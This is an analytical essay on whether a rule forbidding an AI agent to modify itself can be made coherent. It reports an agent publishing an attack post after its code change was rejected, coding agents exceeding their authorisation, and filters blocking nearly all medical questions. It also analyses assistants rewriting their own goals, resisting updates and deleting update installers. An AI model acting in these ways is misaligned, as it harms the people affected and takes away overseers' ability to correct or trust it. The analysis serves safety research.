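A prompt and a weight change can have the same effect on behaviour, so a rule concerned with behaviour has no obvious reason to treat them differently. This may make the broader ban seem more principled, but such equivalences are very easy to find. Suppose a calculator multiplies whatever number it receives by 3. Entering 2 gives 6, which is also what a calculator that multiplies by 6 would give for an input of 1. Entering any number is therefore equivalent to changing the calculator's workings and leaving the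 input at 1.

The same goes for the result about transformers. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. It also holds when attention is replaced with other ways of handling context. The formula therefore cannot show whether a model is learning from a prompt, let alone learning something dangerous. Goldwaser and colleagues similarly caution that a model does not necessarily run a learning algorithm just because weight changes can represent a context.

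There is better evidence that some prompts resemble training. Dherin and colleagues show that, as a model reads a prompt token by token, the equivalent weight changes take the form of gradient steps. They point out that any series of additions can be written this way, so this alone means little. But for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights, they show that reading a set of worked examples is exactly equivalent to one gradient step on the usual squared error. They also tested small transformers on linear regression, where the model has to infer a simple formula from pairs of numbers. Whether a model read the examples or trained on them, the error fell in similar ways and the weight changes pointed in similar directions. An owner who wants to ban learning might reasonably worry about a prompt full of examples, but there is less evidence that a request to meet on Thursday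 resembles training.

Engineers can also make the equivalent change to the weights themselves. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues (2025) run a model on a set of tasks with and without an instruction, and record how the attention outputs differ at each layer. They average these differences and use them to fit one reusable weight change that approximates the instruction's effect on many inputs. This breaks a ban on changing stored weights, although giving the same instruction in a prompt would not.

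The conversion also works in the other direction. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) turns weight updates into "steering prompts", which are adjustments to the model's internal outputs rather than ordinary text. Accuracy stays nearly the same, and the stored weights do not change. An owner who protects only the weights file would therefore miss a change that performs about as well as retraining.

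### Receiving the rule

The office assistant's instructions are part of its context, so the line "never modify yourself" affects the assistant in the same way the Mars prompt affected Gemma. The line can change what the assistant does only if the equivalent weight change is not zero for at least one token.

On the broadest reading, the assistant breaks the rule by receiving it, unless the rule has no effect on the assistant.

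The owner could try to avoid this problem in three ways. First, the owner could argue that the assistant did not modify *itself*, because the owner typed the line. That is fair, but Priya typed her message too, so the same argument would exempt everything anyone sends to the assistant. Second, the owner could say that the rule takes effect only once the assistant has read it. This is consistent, but it exempts only that one line, and Priya's message arrives later. Third, the owner could train the rule into the weights before the assistant starts work. The gradient steps would then happen before the rule is in force, but the assistant still could not read its messages without an equivalent change.

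The paradox is fairly easy to escape, and a person can coherently tell an AI system to leave itself alone. The harder problem is that the assistant still can't work under either of the last two repairs. The first repair lets it work only by no longer counting changes that come from other people's messages, which narrows the rule substantially.

### Models whose weights change as they read

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that weights usually stay fixed after training partly because learning something new can overwrite what a network knew before, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), each update also requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, which many organisations cannot afford.

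Some newer models nevertheless change weights while they read. In *test-time training*, a program updates part of the network on the input that the model is currently processing. The weights that change are called *fast weights*, and the rest are slow weights. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, use one of the existing weight grids in a transformer block as fast weights. The model processes a chunk of text with the current grid, the program takes one gradient step, and the model reads the next chunk with the new grid. The step is

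new W = old W + η VᵀZ,

where Z records the network's internal activity for each token in the chunk and V contains information about the tokens that follow. VᵀZ is a sum of columns multiplied by rows, with one product for each token. Dherin and colleagues' formula has the same basic form, but here the computer really does carry out the addition.

Feng and colleagues added fast weights to a model with 4 billion weights and compared it with a version that had the same extra training but no fast weights. They used RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. At 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 78.7% with fast weights and 74.3% without, and at 128,000 it was 77.0% with them and 74.8% without. At 4,000 tokens, the model with fast weights did slightly worse, at 96.1% against 96.6%. The gains are modest, but they come on long documents, where an office might most want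 help.

The program resets the fast weights to their original values when a new document begins, so an owner who compares the weights at the start and end of the day may find no difference, although they changed many times in between. If the ban covers these temporary changes, the model cannot read a long report in its normal way. A ban on only lasting changes allows it to read the report, but the model could also act on a harmful change before the reset.

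Some of these models would break even the narrower ban on changing weights just by reading the rule. The method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes the prompt into fast weights before the model begins its answer. If the prompt is "never modify yourself", the model's weights have changed by the time it can respond. The weights actually change in memory, so the owner can no longer dismiss the change as a mathematical equivalence.

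Keeping the slow weights fixed does not keep the model's behavior fixed when it reads something new, though the owner might reply that the ban was only ever about those weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) keeps the slow weights fixed and treats the fast weights as a memory of the current text. The slow weights also determine how the model writes to that memory and uses it, so what the model does still depends on what it reads.

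It is also unclear which numbers should count as weights. *Linear attention* needs less computation than standard attention, and it keeps a grid of numbers that it updates as each token arrives. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) points out that earlier researchers have shown one kind of test-time training to be formally a type of linear attention. The widely used Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models contain layers of this general family. An engineer could describe these models as rewriting their weights with every token or as simply reading, depending on whether they call the grid "weights" or "state", though the chip performs the same operations either way.

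*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the division between training and use as giving way to a range of timescales for updates. At the fast end, a grid changes with each token and is discarded when the document ends. Cursor's weights change every few hours, and the changes persist. Some systems in between have a periodic "sleep" phase that moves what they learned in context into long-term weights. A ban that relies on a sharp division between training and use will become harder to apply as more systems work this way.

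### What a ban on either route would cost

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts a language-model agent as learning continually if it uses experience to update its weights, the information it stores outside them, or both. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) measured what each kind of update contributes, so we can estimate how much an agent would lose if a rule forbade one of them.

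The researchers tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Tasks in the same setting overlapped, so experience with one could help with the next. They scored the model on each task before letting it learn from that task. To test learning from context, they put records of the model's earlier attempts into its prompt.

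They also tried two ways to update the weights. The first, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt a task 16 times and makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The second, self-distillation, moves the model towards the answers it would give if it were shown a successful attempt or feedback. The table gives average success rates for the method of selecting earlier attempts that worked best with fixed weights.

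| Weights | No earlier attempts in context | Earlier successful attempts in context |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 48.2% |

The best result was 51.6%. Banning weight updates lowered it by 2.2 percentage points, banning the model from carrying earlier attempts forward in context lowered it by 14.6, and banning both lowered it by 22.8. For this model and these tasks, an owner could forbid weight updates and lose little, but a ban that also covered learning from context would remove most of the benefit of experience.

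The updates also affected how carefully the model worked, which success rates do not fully capture. With earlier attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up things it had already seen, but it also began to skip checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it more often submitted an answer without first running a query to explore the data. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of this checking. A ban on weight updates, presumably adopted for safety, would here have left the owner with a less careful agent.

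The two routes may rank differently on other tasks. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates an agent's weights during deployment and tested it on an adversarial task. Weight updates carried over better to later tasks and caused less forgetting than in-context learning did. An owner whose agent does that kind of work would lose more from a ban on training.

None of the figures in the table measures how much the literal ban would reduce performance. Even the agent that scored 28.8% read each task and the results of its own commands, and adjusted its actions in response. It was also a Qwen3.5 model, so some of its layers updated a grid of numbers as it read. A ban on everything equivalent to a weight change would have stopped it from processing the first task.

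## How the rule forbids memory, promises and ordinary action

An agent built on a language model with fixed weights can carry experience into its next session only through its memory. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the company's model, Claude, can create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. Claude retrieves these files as needed, which keeps its context free for the current task.

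The office assistant's note about Priya works in the same way. On Monday the assistant writes "Priya prefers afternoons". When she asks for another meeting on Tuesday, the assistant looks up her name, which brings the note into its context, and offers her 2 p.m. instead of the 10 a.m. it would otherwise have offered. The weights and the program are the same on both days, but the note has changed the assistant's behaviour, just as an instruction from the owner would have.

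Some agents keep nearly everything distinctive about themselves in such files. One example is OpenClaw, a program that runs a language model as a personal agent on the user's computer. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an OpenClaw agent's workspace includes AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, and MEMORY.md for preferences and key decisions. A new agent also finds a setup script with an instruction to delete it once setup is complete, so the literal ban would prevent the agent from finishing its installation.

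*ASTELD* (2026), which classifies agent designs by their architecture and security, notes that SOUL.md and MEMORY.md are plain text that enters the model's context at startup. An attacker who can edit these files can therefore change the agent's behaviour persistently, and the agent can do the same by editing them itself.

### The Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the library, rejected it, and the agent published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity that the post appeared 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work.

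The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and shared the agent's SOUL.md file, which Shambaugh (2026) reproduced in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back against bullying and champion free speech. It ended by inviting the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. The operator claimed to have supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, and did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added.

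Nobody has established that the agent rewrote its own personality, though people sometimes describe the case that way. Shambaugh gave a 75% probability that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. Within the 75%, Shambaugh thought it most likely that the operator wrote several lines and the agent edited and added others. The file's history might have settled the question, but Slashdot reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine.

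OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* includes a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite the file. The prompt's lines on strong opinions, brevity and swearing closely match those in Rathbun's file, but it does not contain the two lines that the operator could not account for. If the operator pasted in that prompt, the operator chose the edit and the agent made it. The rule "never modify yourself" does not make clear whether such a change counts as the agent's or the operator's.

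The case is weak evidence of how often agents rewrite themselves, and nobody ran Rathbun with a blander file to see whether it would have attacked Shambaugh anyway. But it is clear how the file can affect an agent's behavior. OpenClaw puts the file's text into normal sessions, and its guide recommends editing the file to change how the agent talks. In Hermes, an agent system from Nous Research, SOUL.md replaces the built-in description of the agent's identity.

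An owner therefore has a good reason to stop an agent from editing its SOUL.md. A ban on all stored text that steers the agent later would forbid much more. Rathbun's operator had told it to set up and manage its own scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and finding projects to work on. Each reminder made the agent do something it would not otherwise have done. Without them it would have done very little of its job, which was fixing bugs in scientific software.

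### From memory to action

A rule-writer who accepts that notes count will find it hard to stop at notes. The argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent does later depends on its internal state and on what it observes.
2. Nearly every action leaves a record in the agent's state or changes something that the agent will later observe.
3. So nearly every action changes what the agent does later.

By the behavioural test, nearly every action is then a self-modification.

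The first step is true of any machine, apart from random choices. The second is hard to deny for a language-model agent, because its own outputs usually go into its context. The third does not quite follow, because different inputs can produce the same output. For example, the assistant might book a room for a date that nobody ever asks about again. The argument therefore shows only that nearly every action *may* change later behaviour.

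In practice this gap helps the assistant little. A monitor has to rule on an action before it happens, so a monitor that must prevent every change has to block any action that might cause one. Most successful actions also are certain to change the agent in at least one way, because it stops trying to do what it has just done. For example, if the assistant had not booked the Thursday slot at 9:15, it would still have been looking for one at 9:16.

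The argument applies even to systems without memory. A thermostat switches on the heater, the room warms up, and the thermostat reads the higher temperature and switches the heater off. The thermostat has changed its own later behaviour by warming the room.

A promise is the clearest case among the assistant's ordinary actions, because its purpose is to change the promiser's later conduct. An assistant should not make promises if they cannot affect what it does later. When the assistant emails Priya that she will have an agenda by Wednesday, the email stays in its sent folder and will prompt it to write the agenda. If the assistant loses the email, Priya will prompt it by writing on Wednesday to ask where the agenda is.

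A *calendar entry* influences the assistant entirely from outside. Even if its notes are blank and its session has ended, the assistant will turn down a clashing request when it next looks at the calendar, just as it would if a colleague had made the entry.

Suppose next that an agent builds a calculator and leaves it on a desk. The agent itself is no better at arithmetic, but next week it will use the calculator and give correct answers where it would have made mistakes. Building the calculator has added to what the agent can do without changing its inclinations.

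A delivery robot that carries parcels upstairs drains its battery, so it has to return to its charger, or stops in a corridor, sooner than it otherwise would. Any robot that moves modifies itself in this sense, even if it learns nothing and promises nothing.

### Changes that arrive through observation

The obvious way to fix the rule is to exempt changes that reach the agent through its ordinary inputs. Everitt and colleagues start from the textbook model, in which observation is the only way anything reaches the agent. In this model, a humanoid robot that watches a repair video is making an observation, while one that plugs itself into a terminal and patches its code is bypassing its inputs.

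The exemption permits most of what the assistant does in a day. It may read Priya's message, look at the calendar and find its own promise in the sent folder. It may also use the calculator, because the answer arrives on a display. The robot may turn back when its gauge shows that the battery is low, but the exemption doesn't cover a robot that stops because its battery has run out, since the stop wasn't caused by an observation. This is a strange distinction for a safety rule, but an owner could accept it.

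An exemption for observations would also permit the edits that would worry an owner who had read about Rathbun, because the assistant's own notes reach it as observations. When the assistant reads a line it wrote waiving approval for outsiders, that line is part of its input, like an email. A rewritten SOUL.md reaches the next session the same way.

The owner could narrow the exemption to observations that the agent did not produce, but the assistant also wrote the calendar entry and the promise, so both would again be violations. The assistant could also easily evade the narrower version by asking a colleague to email it a new rule, since a human would have written the email.

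A more promising repair would exempt information but not instructions. The exemption could follow OpenClaw's separation of facts and operating rules into different files, but a language model receives both as text, and a fact can affect the model's behavior as an instruction would. For example, "Priya said that outsiders no longer need approval" is a statement about Priya, so it belongs in MEMORY.md, but the assistant might act on it whether or not she said it.

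### Intended and foreseen changes

Perhaps the rule should cover only changes that the agent makes to itself on purpose. This fits ordinary speech quite well, since we would say that a robot modifies itself when it patches its own code, but not when it drains its battery climbing stairs. The rule would also allow the agent to book a meeting, because the agent's purpose is to arrange the meeting, not to change itself.

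A ban on intended changes would forbid deliberate note-taking, setting reminders and making promises, because these are always attempts to influence one's later behaviour. The assistant writes "Priya prefers afternoons" so that it will book differently in future. The ban would also allow some harmful changes. For example, the assistant might delete a folder to free space on a full disk, knowing that the folder contains the setting that makes it ask about outsiders. The ban would not cover this, because the assistant intended to free space and losing the safeguard was a side effect. A monitor would also have to determine what the assistant intended, probably by relying on the assistant's own explanation.

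The owner might instead forbid every change that the agent could *foresee*. That rule covers the deleted folder but, like the ban on foreseeable training updates, it also covers booking a meeting. An agent that predicts better would be allowed to do less, and it could be allowed to do more if it avoided thinking ahead.

Such a rule would also fail to prevent changes that build up slowly. One of Shambaugh's hypotheses about Rathbun is that its file drifted through many small edits, in a random walk that depended on where the agent started and what it read. The agent might have been able to foresee how each edit would affect its tone, but not that it would end up attacking a stranger. A rule that covers only the harmful effects an agent foresees would permit every one of these edits. Extending the rule to any foreseeable effect would stop the drift, but it would also forbid all useful notes.

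*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes another slow route, called *error reproduction*. An agent infers a faulty rule from its experience and stores it. The rule influences the agent's actions, and records of these go into its memory. Someone then deletes the rule, but when the agent next reviews its records for lessons, it finds its own mistaken actions and infers the same rule again. The researchers found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but do not prove it.

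The table applies each exemption to the same events. In the last column, any foreseeable change to later behaviour counts.

| Event | Changes through observation are exempt | Only intended changes count | Only foreseeable changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a meeting | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Promising an agenda | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Building a calculator for later use | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
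| Draining the battery on a delivery | Allowed until it is empty | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Deleting a folder that holds a safeguard, to free space | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Noting that Priya prefers afternoons | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Noting that outsiders no longer need approval | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last two rows are identical, although one note is useful and the other removes a safeguard. The assistant deliberately writes both notes in the same file, knowing it will read them later. They differ only in what they will lead it to do. An exemption based on how a change is made, or on the agent's state of mind, cannot separate them unless it also depends on their content.

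### Whether waiting complies

If ordinary actions break the rule, the assistant can still try doing nothing. But time passes while it waits. At 9:00 it could have offered Priya a slot at 9:30, and at 10:00 it cannot. New messages have arrived, and if the system logs them, its memory has changed as well:

new memory = old memory + the action taken + what the agent observed.

Choosing the null action removes only the middle entry from this sum. A robot that stands still also keeps using its battery. OpenClaw agents can have a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which *Agents of Chaos* describes as a checklist for periodic background check-ins, so an agent that receives no messages may still run regularly and read something.

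Whether any of this breaks the rule depends on the comparison. The behavioural test compares how the agent behaves after an event with how it would have behaved without it, so when the event is waiting, someone has to specify what would have happened instead. If the designer compares every action with the null action, waiting always complies, but only because it is being compared with itself. If booking the meeting gives the assistant a different afternoon from the one it would have had after waiting, then waiting would fail the same test with booking as the standard.

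The designer could instead compare the agent with its own state a moment earlier. This sounds more neutral and is closer to what "never modify yourself" appears to mean. But an assistant with a running clock and a log would then break the rule even by waiting, so it would have no permitted option. The owner could freeze the whole machine to prevent any change, but it would break the rule as soon as someone restarted it and it read the new date.

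Everitt and colleagues' definition avoids the problem because an agent that keeps its policy has not modified itself, whether it waits or books the meeting.

### What agents lose without persistent memory

A moderate owner might let the assistant work normally within a session but forbid it to carry anything into the next. Researchers have measured the effect of a similar restriction by running the same agent on the same tasks, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before each task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the reset runs show what the model can do without memory of earlier tasks, so that its general ability is not mistaken for a benefit of memory.

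*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six kinds of task in which earlier problems contain clues to later ones. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, some of the tables change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

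The researchers scored the benefit of memory as

gain = (score with memory − score with resets) / (maximum score − score with resets).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 with resets and 55 with memory has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. All twelve combinations of model and memory system had a positive average gain, ranging from 6.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which simply kept the full history in their context. Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gain of 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, while the top-ranked system gained very little on poker, changes to a codebase or studies of disease outbreaks.

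Some tasks depend mostly on memory. One of the six tasks is to map the transmitters on a radio band from 90 scans, and transmitters often fall silent for long periods. An agent that sees only the current scan cannot report a transmitter that is silent during that scan.

On longer projects, a reset seems mainly to slow an agent down. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. They scored efficiency on a 100-point scale, with higher scores for finding good solutions early. Every agent scored higher when it kept the session and files from earlier problems. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 each gained about 21 points, Opus 5 gained 7.5, GPT-5.6-Sol about 6, and GPT-5.4 only 3.

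Memory improved the score of Sonnet's final solutions by 7.6 points, but it changed the other four agents' scores by less than one point in either direction. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points, but by the deadline they led by only 1.2. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs per agent and sequence, so the small differences may be noise. An owner with time to spare could apparently reset most of these agents with little effect on their final scores, at least on half-hour problems.

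In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its memory tool, combined with a feature that clears old material out of the context, improved performance by 39% on an internal test of multi-step search. Clearing the context alone improved performance by 29%, so the memory tool added much less than 39%.

Memory can also make an agent worse. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested robot agents with records of up to three earlier attempts. Two models improved slightly, while a third improved on one task and got slightly worse on another. The researchers suspect some records were false, because the agents labelled their own attempts as successes or failures and were sometimes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept condensing its notes. The notes helped at first, but the model eventually did worse than it would have with no memory.

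So it matters what an agent stores. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested this with three models on three benchmarks: household tasks in a text-based world, online shopping and simple science experiments. They gave each memory system ten rounds of practice before testing it on new tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
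|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct, a standard agent design) | 40.6% |
| Records of its earlier attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries that it inferred from them | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, plus guidance that it writes for one task and then discards | 59.9% |

Forbidding all memory would have lowered performance by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on which memory system the agent lost. Forbidding the agent only to store rules for itself would not have lowered performance on average, because agents that kept only records did better than those that kept both records and rules. This is encouraging for an owner who mainly fears a note like the one about outsiders. But the records still include what the agent did while following guidance that has since been discarded, so the agent can learn from them a rule it was not allowed to write down.

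## What a system does when every useful option breaks the rule

An agent that may not keep notes between sessions can still do a fair amount of work, but a broader ban can leave it with no useful option that obeys the rule. What it does then depends on how its designer built the rule into the way it makes choices. It may do nothing, but under some designs it makes the very change that its owner wanted to prevent.

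### Three options for the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant has a week of meetings to arrange and three options. It can do nothing, for 0 points, or arrange the meetings carefully, for 10. It can also rewrite its own goal to cover only this week's bookings, which saves the time it would have spent keeping later weeks in order and earns 12 points for this week. Without a rule against self-modification, it rewrites its goal, and next Monday the owner has an assistant whose goal doesn't cover that week's meetings.

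The owner wants the careful option. Under a penalty, the assistant still picks the option with the highest value of R(a) − λM(a), but the self-modification score M(a) can now be any number from 0 upwards. The table shows three ways to assign this score. Each group of three numbers is for doing nothing, working carefully and rewriting the goal, in that order. The hard constraint allows only options that score 0.

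| What counts as self-modification | Scores | Values when λ = 3 | Values when λ = 20 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the null action | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 7, 9: rewrites its goal | 0, −10, −8: does nothing | Does nothing |
| Everything, including the null action | 1, 1, 1 | −3, 7, 9: rewrites its goal | −20, −10, −8: rewrites its goal | No option left |
| Everything except the null action, by degree | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 7, −3: works carefully | 0, −10, −88: does nothing | Does nothing |

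In the top row, careful work counts as self-modification because it involves notes and calendar entries. It receives the same penalty as the goal rewrite, so the rewrite scores 2 points higher at every weight. The assistant rewrites its goal if the weight is below 12 and does nothing if it is above 12. No weight makes it work carefully, so the owner can choose only between the feared rewrite and no meetings.

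*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a general guarantee for penalties of this form. Let B be the largest advantage in task value that any option has over a baseline action, and let κ be the lowest penalty score of any harmful option. If λ is greater than B/κ, the system will not choose a harmful option. If the baseline is doing nothing, B is 12 and κ is 1, so the threshold is again 12. The guarantee is sound, but it doesn't ensure that any work gets done, and here the assistant satisfies it by doing nothing.

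The middle row is worse. There, even the null action counts as self-modification, as it might if the designer compares the assistant with its own state a moment earlier. A measure that gives every available option the same score is *saturated*. Its penalty takes the same amount off each option, so their order is the same at any weight, and the assistant rewrites its goal as if there were no rule. An owner who raises the penalty only makes all three numbers more negative.

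In the bottom row, the designer grades self-modification by how much it matters. Careful work scores higher than the goal rewrite when 10 − λ is more than 12 − 5λ, or λ is above 0.5. It scores higher than doing nothing when λ is below 10. Any λ between 0.5 and 10 therefore gives the owner what they wanted.

That range depends on the numbers. Careful work earns 10 points per unit of self-modification, and the goal rewrite earns 2.4. If the rewrite were worth more than 50 points, it would earn more per unit than careful work, and no weight would make the assistant choose careful work. The penalty also discourages small jobs. At a weight of 3, the assistant would skip any task that scores 1 for self-modification and is worth less than 3 points, so it could be active or inert depending on the day's tasks. Finding a good weight is also a known problem with impact measures, formulas that penalise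 an agent's side effects.

A constraint can also use grades. If the designer allows any score up to 1, the assistant works carefully no matter how much the rewrite is worth. This rule is better than any in the table, but it works only because someone decided that a calendar entry scores 1 and a new goal scores 5, and "Never modify yourself" includes no such scale.

### When no option is left

If a hard constraint forbids every action, including the null action, the choice has no mathematical solution. A computer running the assistant's program will still do something, and what it does may depend on incidental details of the code.

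In Python, a program that looks for the largest item in an empty list stops with an error unless the programmer has supplied a default. A solver, which finds the best option under constraints, typically reports that the problem is infeasible and leaves the next step to the program that called it. Another common design keeps the forbidden options on the list and gives each a value of minus infinity. If every option is forbidden, they all tie, and NumPy, a library for numerical work, returns the first one. An assistant would then do nothing if "do nothing" came first on its list, but would rewrite its goal if it listed its options from most to least valuable.

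Programmers also sometimes write a prohibition as a very large penalty, such as a billion points. This works like a hard constraint as long as at least one permitted option remains. When none remains, every option loses the same billion points, so the system again chooses the goal rewrite.

A careful designer picks a *fallback* in advance, an action for the system to take when it finds no permitted option. It could halt, repeat the last approved action, ask a human, or pass the task to another system. If every option breaks the rule, the assistant uses the fallback for every decision, so the fallback determines its behaviour. An assistant that halts does nothing, while one that asks sends its owner a question about each of Priya's messages. Either way, the designer has implicitly exempted the fallback from the rule, since halting and asking also change what the assistant does later.

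Anthropic's filters for dangerous topics show how much a fallback can matter. When a filter flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's service could send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the filters were strict enough to downgrade the question "What is protein?" shortly after launch, though Fable soon answered it normally. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index, and it counted those answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with the older model's answers and one that counted each refusal as a failure.

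When no older model took over, a question blocked by the filters got no answer. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports tests of this setup, run through Anthropic's programming interface. On a set of rare-disease cases, the interface returned an empty reply to 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Opus 4.8, the model that would have taken over elsewhere, refused none of them. With that fallback, a doctor would have received an answer, though an imperfect one.

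### Staying unmodified as a goal

"Do not modify yourself" restricts what an agent may do. "See to it that you stay unmodified" instead gives the agent a goal, which it might not achieve by doing nothing.

Suppose the office assistant earns a point for each day it remains unchanged. It then has a reason to resist repair, just as an assistant told "never be modified" does. It might cancel an update the company has planned, or persuade someone that the update is unnecessary.

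The goal can even give the assistant a reason to modify itself. If the assistant deletes the program that installs its updates, it makes one change today and prevents dozens later. The goal favours this deletion if the assistant counts changes over the whole year, even though the restriction forbids it.

Observations can break the rule in the same way. If its beliefs count as part of the assistant, each message from Priya may change it, so the assistant does better by keeping the mailbox closed. This is a more extreme result than the survival agent's, since that agent still had good reason to keep learning.

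An agent can also acquire a motive to protect its goal without anyone writing a rule. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agents that differ in how they evaluate a change to themselves. To see the difference, suppose the office assistant's choice about its goal covers two weeks, the rewrite is available only in the first week, and points measure success by the original goal. Careful work earns 10 points each week, 20 in total. The rewrite earns 12 points in the first week and none in the second, because the assistant no longer cares about the second week's meetings.

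An *ignorant* agent assumes that its future self will keep acting as it does now. It rewrites its goal because it expects 12 points this week and 10 next week, but that prediction is wrong. A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. It would prefer a goal that gives full marks to everything, like the one the chess agent installed through its text interface. A *realistic* agent predicts how the rewrite will change its behavior and judges the result by its present goal. It works carefully because it expects 20 points from doing so and only 12 from rewriting its goal.

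Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy modifies itself only in ways that leave it acting equally well by its original goal. They therefore think that penalizing all self-modification, though easy, is unnecessary for a well-built agent. The penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster, and they expect that a utility function allowing only harmless changes would be hard to write.

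The realistic agent will resist if its designers gave it the wrong goal and later try to correct it. If they built it to revise its goal as it learns what people want, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, because each revision looks like a loss by its present goal. It would then be breaking the restriction to serve something very like the goal of staying unmodified. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because trying uncertain options usually lowers the score it expects.

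These results concern idealised agents that know exactly what each modification will do, so they do not show that an assistant built on a language model would cancel its own update. They still give a rule-writer a reason to prefer the wording that restricts actions, and to state explicitly that other people may change the system.

### How language models read a rule

A language model has the rule as text in its context, and its training determines how it interprets that text. It does not normally calculate R(a) − λM(a) for each option, so the owner has no penalty weight to adjust. But the model may, like the secretary, take "never modify yourself" to be about something technical.

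Nobody seems to have published a test of what a system does in this situation. Researchers could give a model the literal ban and a day of ordinary work, then count its violations and the tasks it finished. In the closest experiment, reported in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026), prompts forbidding an agent to change six of its own settings worked only on requests phrased in the same terms as the prohibition.

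*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tested the opposite case by having models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before anything else, over as many as 20 rounds. In one condition, concerned with happiness, GPT-5.1 gave itself a long series of permissions, including "It is okay to plainly like how you work." One of its final prompts was 2,813 words long. The result shows that a model may rewrite a lot when invited to, but it provides little evidence about what a model would do when forbidden to change itself.

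Research on how models apply other rules gives some idea of how they might read the ban. A standard example is an apartment owner's rule against wearing shoes inside, meant to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the letter of the rule but does not defeat its purpose. People consider both the wording and the purpose when they decide whether the guest broke the rule. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, language models' judgements correlated very highly with people's. This suggests that a model would go on booking meetings under the literal ban. But repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from a group of people, so a model that misreads a rule will probably do so in the same way every time.

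Models may also lean towards broad readings. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared several models' default judgements with broad and narrow interpretations of the same rules. Most models favoured broad readings overall, but this varied by rule. Broad readings prevailed completely for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, while most models preferred a narrower reading of a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. A ban on self-modification sounds more like the rule about existential risk, so a model might stretch it to cover a notes file. This is a guess by analogy, and the models in the study are more than a year old. The disagreements between models may be a safer guide. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a consensus in more than half of the scenarios, so two assistants with the same ban could well treat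 the notes file differently.

Coding agents seem to rely heavily on the exact wording of a limit. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks in which they could do more than they were asked. One was to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. When the prompt spelled out what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code never exceeded that authorisation in the paired scenarios. When the researchers removed only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs.

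Qu and colleagues conclude that agents match the text of such a statement and do not work out the limits for themselves. Another possible explanation is that clear instructions work. Either explanation is a problem for "never modify yourself", which lists no files or settings for an agent to match. An agent might edit its approval setting despite the ban because the ban doesn't mention approval.

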